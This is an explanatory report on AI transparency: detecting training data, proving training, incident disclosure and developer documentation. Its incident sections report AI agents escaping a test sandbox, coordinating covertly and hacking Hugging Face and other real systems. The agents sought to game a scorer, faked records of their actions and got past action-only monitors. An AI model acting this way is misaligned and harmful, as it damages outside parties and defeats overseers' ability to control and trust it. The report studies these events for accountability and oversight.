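Weak evidence about single documents can add up when a developer has used either all or none of a collection. Suppose a test scores documents from the training set 0.1 standard deviations higher, on average, than other documents. A training document would score higher than an outside one only about 53% of the time. But if a newspaper compares 2,000 suspect articles with 2,000 that the developer cannot have used, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or about 0.032. A difference of 0.1 is more than three times that, and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

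This approach, called dataset inference, assumes that the two sets are alike in every other way. If the suspect articles were 0.1 standard deviations easier to predict for some unrelated reason, the newspaper would get the same result.

Even one writer's blog can violate the assumption that the suspect and comparison texts come from the same distribution. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a blogger's posts into three sets and trained a model on one of them. They then applied dataset inference to the two unseen sets, treating one as the suspect set and the other as the comparison set. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the suspect posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in the posts' topics. Such errors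 would probably be easier to make in a real dispute, where an author could also choose unusual comparison texts to incriminate a developer.

Zhao and colleagues generated the comparison texts. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the originals did not work, because it overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", which made the paraphrases easy to identify. They instead trained a generator on the suspect texts and had it write new endings for passages. They also trained two classifiers to tell real texts from generated ones. One received only the text, while the other also received a measure of how well the suspect model predicted it. If the second classifier does better, that is evidence that the developer used the real texts. They report that this method detected training sets reliably, with few false alarms.

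Zhang and colleagues raise an objection that better comparison texts cannot remove. Suppose a developer excludes a famous novel from its data but keeps reviews that quote it. The model will predict the novel better than it predicts unpublished texts, so even a careful statistical test could wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the novel. The objection is weaker for obscure works that nobody quotes.

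### Evidence planted in advance

Authors can avoid these problems by putting something random into their work before they publish it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. It later checks how strongly the model favours the real number over the billion possible ones. If the developer did not use the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the chance that it is among the first k of N possibilities is at most

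k / N.

If the planted item, called a canary, ranks among the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The publisher can calculate this without knowing anything about the developer's data or training a second model. Statistical watermarks, which subtly alter the text, use the same principle.

Canaries cannot help with text that is already online. A developer might also remove them when cleaning its data, or the model might not memorise a number it sees only once.

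Another approach is to make the model reproduce a long passage. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence, because a model is very unlikely to write a long, distinctive text by chance. But Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models completed passages word for word even though their training data contained no matching fragments. The models had apparently pieced the text together from similar material. An accuser would therefore have to show that the passage was long and unusual enough to rule this out.

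Failure to extract a passage from a model does not prove that the passage was absent from its training data. Among the documents that Hayes and colleagues had correctly identified as training data, even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

### Test questions in the training set

When a test of a model's abilities is published as a file, its questions are in a fixed order. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes how Oren and colleagues used this order to check whether a model was trained on the file. A model that was not trained on it should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. If an outsider compares the published order with 99 random ones, such a model would give the published order the highest probability only one time in 100. The method does not require the training data, but it fails if the developer shuffled the questions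 or the model learned them from paraphrases.

Another method is to test a model on newly written questions. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, by writing a second set of matching difficulty. A model that does much better on the published questions may have trained on them.

Tools that read a model's internals have not done better so far. One team trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether it had seen a text. The probe's AUROC was 69.8% when the texts differed by date, but only 54.0% and 51.9% on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions once or twice. Braun's more careful version, which subtracts the differences between the questions themselves, also found no contamination in the deliberately contaminated models. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted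 for the uncertainty in the correction. White-box access therefore does not yet make up for missing records, and a developer could check for contamination far more easily by searching its own data.

### Tracing an output to its sources

People with the training data can ask which examples led a model to produce a particular output. In one copyright case, a US court has allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's data. The obvious first step is a text search, but Shen and colleagues warn that searching only for exact phrases would miss paraphrases and translations. A matching passage may also have had no effect on the output.

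Training-data attribution tries to measure how a training example affects a model's answer. Ideally, researchers would remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed. Retraining a large model is impractical, so they estimate the change from gradients, which show how a small adjustment to each weight would affect the model's error.

Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the gradient of a training example is (2, 1), that of the output in question is (1, 0), and training moves the weights by 0.1 times the gradient in the direction that reduces the error. Training on the example then changes the error on the output by about

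−0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) = −0.2,

so the example made that output more likely. An example with a gradient of (0, 3) would have had no effect. Influence functions refine this estimate by allowing for the way the weights interact.

A real calculation has to handle billions of parameters for each of millions or billions of examples. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they searched only part of the training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched the full training set of an 8-billion-parameter model, which contained 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their method was the best at finding examples that influenced the model's answers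 to factual questions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the facts.

Attribution methods, which estimate how much each training passage affected a model's answer, may be hard to use for paying authors or settling copyright claims. The passage that states a fact may have affected the answer less than many others that only mention similar people or places. Researchers cannot check the estimates for the largest models by retraining those models, so a court would have to trust a method that its designers have tested mainly on smaller models.

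Attribution requires the training data, the weights and a great deal of computing power, so it is most useful to developers. An auditor with the weights and a copy of an unreported dataset could use attribution to test whether the model was trained on it, but would first have to guess which dataset to try.

### Proving how a model was trained

A developer could instead prove to an inspector what it trained on, without publishing the data. One way is to save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training and log which data was used between them. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

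A dishonest developer can forge its training logs. Two runs of the same training rarely match exactly, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, which the developer can exploit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can construct a plausible training log that leaves out a document it used, and so deny a correct accusation.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose ways to make training logs harder to forge in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the inspector a hash of its data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. It must also fix the random numbers for training in advance, so that it cannot choose convenient ones later. The inspector then checks whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data listed just before it in the log. Models briefly overfit to data they have just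 seen, but they would not show this effect on data that a forger added to the log afterwards. In the researchers' experiments, these checks caught all the attacks known from earlier work on training logs.

An inspector must repeat more of the training to catch smaller amounts of cheating. Suppose a log has 10,000 intervals and the developer falsified 100. Repeating 20 random intervals would find a false one only about 18% of the time, even if the inspector recognised every fake they repeated. Repeating 300 would raise this to 95%, using 3% of the computation of the original training. If only one interval were false, the inspector would have to repeat nearly all of them for the same chance of finding it. Small amounts of hidden data, such as a single pirated book, are therefore much harder to rule out than a large undisclosed dataset.

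This kind of inspector has to see the data and weights, which developers may resist. Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust by sealing the data inside a protected part of a chip, which then signs a statement of which program it ran. Shen and colleagues say more research is needed to make this work for modern training, and outsiders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer proves that it trained a model on a fixed dataset using a given procedure, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed more than ten minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate a run of a million steps would take about 19 years, and the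 largest language models have some 100,000 times as many parameters.

Even a perfect proof would only link a model to certain files, not show who wrote them or whether the developer had permission to use them. Shen and colleagues also note that a tiny change to a text produces a completely different hash. So a developer could prove that the published edition of a novel was not in its training set even if the set contained a copy with one typing error corrected.

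## Incidents and unexpected behaviour in frontier models

Developers usually know where a model's training data came from, even when they keep it secret, but they know much less about what the model will do. Emergent behaviour therefore tends to be unknown to both developers and regulators at first. Developers usually notice it first, because they run the model and keep the logs, and this creates an information asymmetry.

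### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use. The other was a research model trained to be highly persistent, which OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the models as tens of thousands of agents, each working through a task by itself with software tools. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program.

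The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both through a server that supplied them with software packages. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

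| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw such activity around this date |
| 27 June | An alert led to the agents' message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
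| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI's responders |
| 8 July | A day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off the intruder on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
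| 20 July | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the incident | The public |

For a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face knew that it had had an intruder but not who it was. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved earlier in the month but thought it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, led its staff to a store of stolen passwords and access keys. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. The companies identified the source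 of the attack by comparing records, without needing to explain anything about the models.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw earlier warning signs, with agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the public learned this only in August. OpenAI states that even the company's leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

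Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time.

### When officials found out

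Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

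Both accounts could be true, since a company can inform the Commission without informing Parliament. But OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face only on 20 July and published the next day, so the Commission could have had little more than a day's notice of that connection.

In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The incident stayed secret for weeks, Euronews (2026) reported in September. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the company knew before the regulator did.

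### METR's access

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided far more. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. To check their coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one.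 From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Other auditors could use this method when a developer chooses the evidence, although here the messages also came from OpenAI.

METR had good records but no access to the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The investigators therefore could not change an agent's instructions and run it again, the method Karvonen and colleagues used to test explanations of odd behaviour. They also could not look for evidence of motive in the model's internal activity.

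OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

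The amount of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Even specialists with the right records can face an expertise gap if they have no time to read them.

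### What the agents' reasoning showed about motive

The agents' written reasoning suggests a stranger explanation for the attack than the obvious one, that they wanted to steal the answers to the test.

Many ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

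Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they thought the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test apparently had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Someone who saw only a log of their actions would probably not have learned that a false belief motivated so much of the attack.

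The investigators used an AI classifier to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
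| To carry out another agent's request or do its share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two groups of investigators therefore emphasised different motives even though both had access to the agents' reasoning. Readers cannot settle the question because they have only the published extracts.

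The evidence about what the agents knew is clearer. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but this was rare. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

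METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its actions. All these cases were small tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated scorer and very rarely about deceiving people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is consistent with METR's finding only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

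An agent's reasoning can show why it took a particular step, but not how it developed the tendency to take such steps. To investigate this, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs. It found that cheating, tampering with the surrounding computer systems and serious unauthorised communication had become more common during training. Training had sometimes rewarded these behaviours. For example, one agent found a way to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward for a perfect match.

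This explanation is plausible and specific, but it relies on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation did not cover the training runs, and OpenAI removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained the research model.

### Anthropic's incidents

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic published its conclusions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

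OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers to reach the internet, whereas a configuration error had connected Anthropic's models to it. Anthropic had also told its models that they were in a simulation. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A Claude model that sincerely believed it was attacking a simulated company would have made an understandable mistake.

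To reach that judgement, an investigator needs to know what a model took to be true as well as what it did. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may issue exactly the same commands as one that disregards real harm. The distinction also affects the remedy, because correcting the network settings would prevent a repeat of the same accident, but a model that ignores signs of real harm needs different training.

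Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had tried to deceive the scorer. This does not establish that Claude is more honest, because the models faced different tests and Anthropic was assessing its own model. Its assessment also does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

### How far to trust written reasoning

A chain of thought can omit things that influenced the model's answer. Researchers test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

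Later models trained to reason at length did better but still left a lot out of their written reasoning. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' more recent descriptions of Claude's internal activity also suggested that it sometimes recognised it was being tested without writing this down.

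The Hugging Face transcripts still have some value as evidence despite these results. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it would struggle to carry out a hacking campaign lasting several days without written plans. The agents' actions and their messages to one another also matched much of their reasoning. For instance, they kept researching the scorer after they had the answers, which makes little sense if getting the answers was their only goal.

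Written reasoning is also stronger evidence of misconduct than of innocence. If an agent writes that it is cheating and then cheats, there is little reason to doubt what it wrote. But an agent that never mentions deceiving people may have had no such aim, or may not have needed to write it down. METR's conclusion that the agents were interested in the scorer is therefore better supported than its conclusion that they rarely tried to deceive people.

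This kind of evidence may become less useful as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

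Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). Developers improve pretraining to make models more capable in general, so they may unintentionally weaken written reasoning as a source of evidence.

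Training can also affect what a model writes. METR noticed that the agents worried about the scorer reading their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what they write in their chains of thought. A regulator that receives transcripts should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning. The regulator cannot determine this from the transcripts alone, but might be able to from the training records.

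### Monitoring reasoning on a large scale

OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence about how well the system would detect a new kind of incident.

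Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much protection. Misconduct that is obvious to someone reading one transcript may be hard to find among millions. When misconduct is rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise many more false alerts than real ones, as with the probe for falsified reports. Staff might then start to dismiss alerts.

In June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to the agents' message board but still let the test continue. Better explanations would not have helped unless someone had acted on them. OpenAI's new procedure is meant to prevent this. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

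### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can cover only what someone noticed. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach if Hugging Face had not detected the intruder or if the agents had not set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems. Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone undetected. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

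Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

Companies also choose what to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report does not include the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR describes these instructions only in general terms, saying that they told each agent to use the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for publishing almost none of the models' reasoning word for word. METR's extracts provide some of that reasoning, but not for the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on after the period METR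 examined. Axios reports that the agents in that attack could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

A report about a model's motives may also draw attention away from the people who ran the model. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigations focused on the models could help the company build its defence. They want investigators to examine how managers designed and supervised the tests. Investigators would need emails and meeting notes, not the agents' reasoning, to learn why OpenAI let the test continue in June and why executives rejected their employees' warnings. The public knows about those warnings only because journalists saw the messages.

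METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would make it harder for a company to publish only the cases that suit it, if the researchers could see the whole log. The researchers would also need to test the company's monitoring, because a company that rarely checks its models for misconduct will record few incidents.

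## Surveys of what developers disclose

For most models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes at release and what it tells its business customers. Researchers survey these disclosures by listing facts a developer could publish and checking which ones it published. The developer knows nearly all of these facts or could look them up, so the surveys mostly measure how much developers withhold.

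### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known survey is Stanford's annual index. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage and monitoring.

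Seven companies wrote reports answering the 100 questions. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
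| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The paper gives two 2025 scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones consistent with the overall average. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have replaced.

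Companies differed most in how much they disclosed about building their models. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model is small, with a total cost that IBM put at about $10 million, and competitors have less to learn from a small model than from a frontier one.

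The next table shows the average share of points that companies earned on some of the subjects.

| Subject | Example of a question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | Does the developer recommend protections against attacks? | 75% |
| Acceptable use | Which uses does the developer forbid? | 69% |
| Risks | Did the developer test for risks and publish the results at release? | 32% |
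| Sources of training data | What are the five largest sources of licensed data? | 31% |
| Impact | Which products use the model? | 29% |
| Computing | How much computation did the final training run take? | 26% |
| Usage | How much do people use the model? | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | Which languages does the data contain? | 15% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of their models' risks at release. Capability results help companies sell a model, while publishing its risks could help someone sue them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so readers could not tell how much of a model's high score came from answers already in its training data.

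### The fall since 2024

The average fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers assessed a different set of companies and changed the questions, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators as they were and writing 55 new ones. They also raised the standard. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

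Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes one of these problems, and seven of those nine did worse in 2025. Individual answers are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that listed the kinds of harmful behaviour the company tried to prevent, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Some companies did become more secretive, though the Index cannot show by how much overall.

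The EU's public summaries of training data may raise scores for training data in future editions, because the researchers matched their questions to the EU's template for those summaries.

### What a score can and cannot show

A company earns a point by answering a question in enough detail. The published method has no step for verifying answers, so a company that invented its energy figures would score the same as one that measured them. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it, so even a perfect score would not mean that the public had all 100 facts.

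Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company disclose new information, which can raise its score, but companies that decline may also be more secretive to begin with. Ten other companies that the researchers contacted, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, did not take part and have no score. The researchers disclose that the Stanford centre that runs the Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and say these did not affect the results.

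A different choice of questions can reverse a developer's ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI about 80%, among its highest scores, while the Index put it joint last with 14 points. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and critical risks and 1% for energy use and sustainability. It also covers a later xAI model and uses language models for grading. A buyer worried about dangerous misuse and an author worried about copyright would reasonably care about different questions, so the individual answers are more useful than the total.

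### Model cards and system cards

Much of the information behind these scores comes from model cards. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations in a standard format that researchers proposed in 2019. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model.

System cards for leading models have become very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, which would take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Some consist mostly of capability scores, while others concentrate on safety. Companies often run different tests, and when they use the same one, they may give the model different tools or more time to reason. A reader comparing two system cards may therefore be unable to tell which model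 is safer.

Developers of smaller models disclose technical details more often than safety information. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability. The cards used 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so a program that searched for one heading would miss most of the relevant information.

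The same researchers also scored 50 models using everything they could find online. The largest loss was for tests of deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Some of this may be reasonable, because the sample included vision models, and testing some of those for deception may make little sense.

Surveys disagree about how complete model cards are. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that the cards in its collection contained almost nothing about performance and little about safety and ethics, whereas Mamirov and colleagues found test scores in nearly all of theirs. The two surveys used different samples and categories. Counting completed sections can also mislead. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (2026) examined machine-readable lists of what goes into a model and found that a completed field can make the documentation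 look better than it is.

Public information can also be hard to find. Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of their AI agent. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. A small business choosing a model will probably miss more than these specialists did.

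### What downstream developers need

Suppose a software company uses a commercial language model to summarise patients' notes for hospitals. To do this safely, it needs to know:

- whether the developer has tested the model on medical text and in the languages its customers use
- what kinds of mistakes the model is known to make
- which safeguards the developer provides, and which the software company has to add
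- where the training data came from, and whether it included similar patients
- when the developer will change or withdraw the model.

The company can investigate mistakes by testing the model on its own examples, but it can't learn from testing where the data came from or when the next update is due.

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act has required the developer of a general-purpose model to give anyone who intends to build it into an AI system enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, licence and technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not mention test results or known failures, so a company that wants those has to rely on the general duty. The developer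 may also protect its trade secrets.

The EU's voluntary code of practice turns these duties into a model documentation form. The form marks which items a developer gives to downstream companies and which it gives only to authorities, such as the amount of computation and energy used in training. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer downstream companies' reasonable requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

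When a developer withholds the amount of computation used to train a model, companies that modify the model can have trouble working out their legal duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company takes on a model provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Of the companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer published the computation for their final training runs, so most companies that modify a model cannot calculate this threshold. The guidelines provide fixed thresholds for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original figure.

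Article 53(1)(b) does not cover models under a free and open-source licence unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Someone who builds on a smaller open model may therefore have its weights but no right to its documentation. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of the models the Index assessed, yet they averaged 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

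### What downstream developers receive

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. The four in the Index averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This pattern would help downstream developers if it holds, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms focused on business customers.

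The public record has large gaps on subjects that matter to these customers. Six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size, architecture and the models they were derived from. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the software around it, such as login controls and activity logs. A company handling patients' notes would need to know about both.

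The Index counts only public information, and a large customer may receive more under a confidential contract. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, just over half of builders thought current practices met their needs very well, but that group included people who develop models themselves. Neither survey shows whether companies now receive the documents that Article 53(1)(b) requires.

Companies that had signed the code of practice averaged 45 points, compared with 34 for other companies. But the code appeared only midway through the researchers' work, so signing it had probably made little difference by 2025.

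IBM and Writer told the researchers that they do not know how much their business customers use their models or for what purposes.

### Information lost when models change

Documentation describes a model at one moment, but its developer and customers may change it later. Downstream companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples. Wan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which found that this can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless. The original safety results then no longer apply to the product, and the original developer may never learn of the change. The downstream company has to repeat the tests, and it needs to know what they were to do so properly. In the Index, only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

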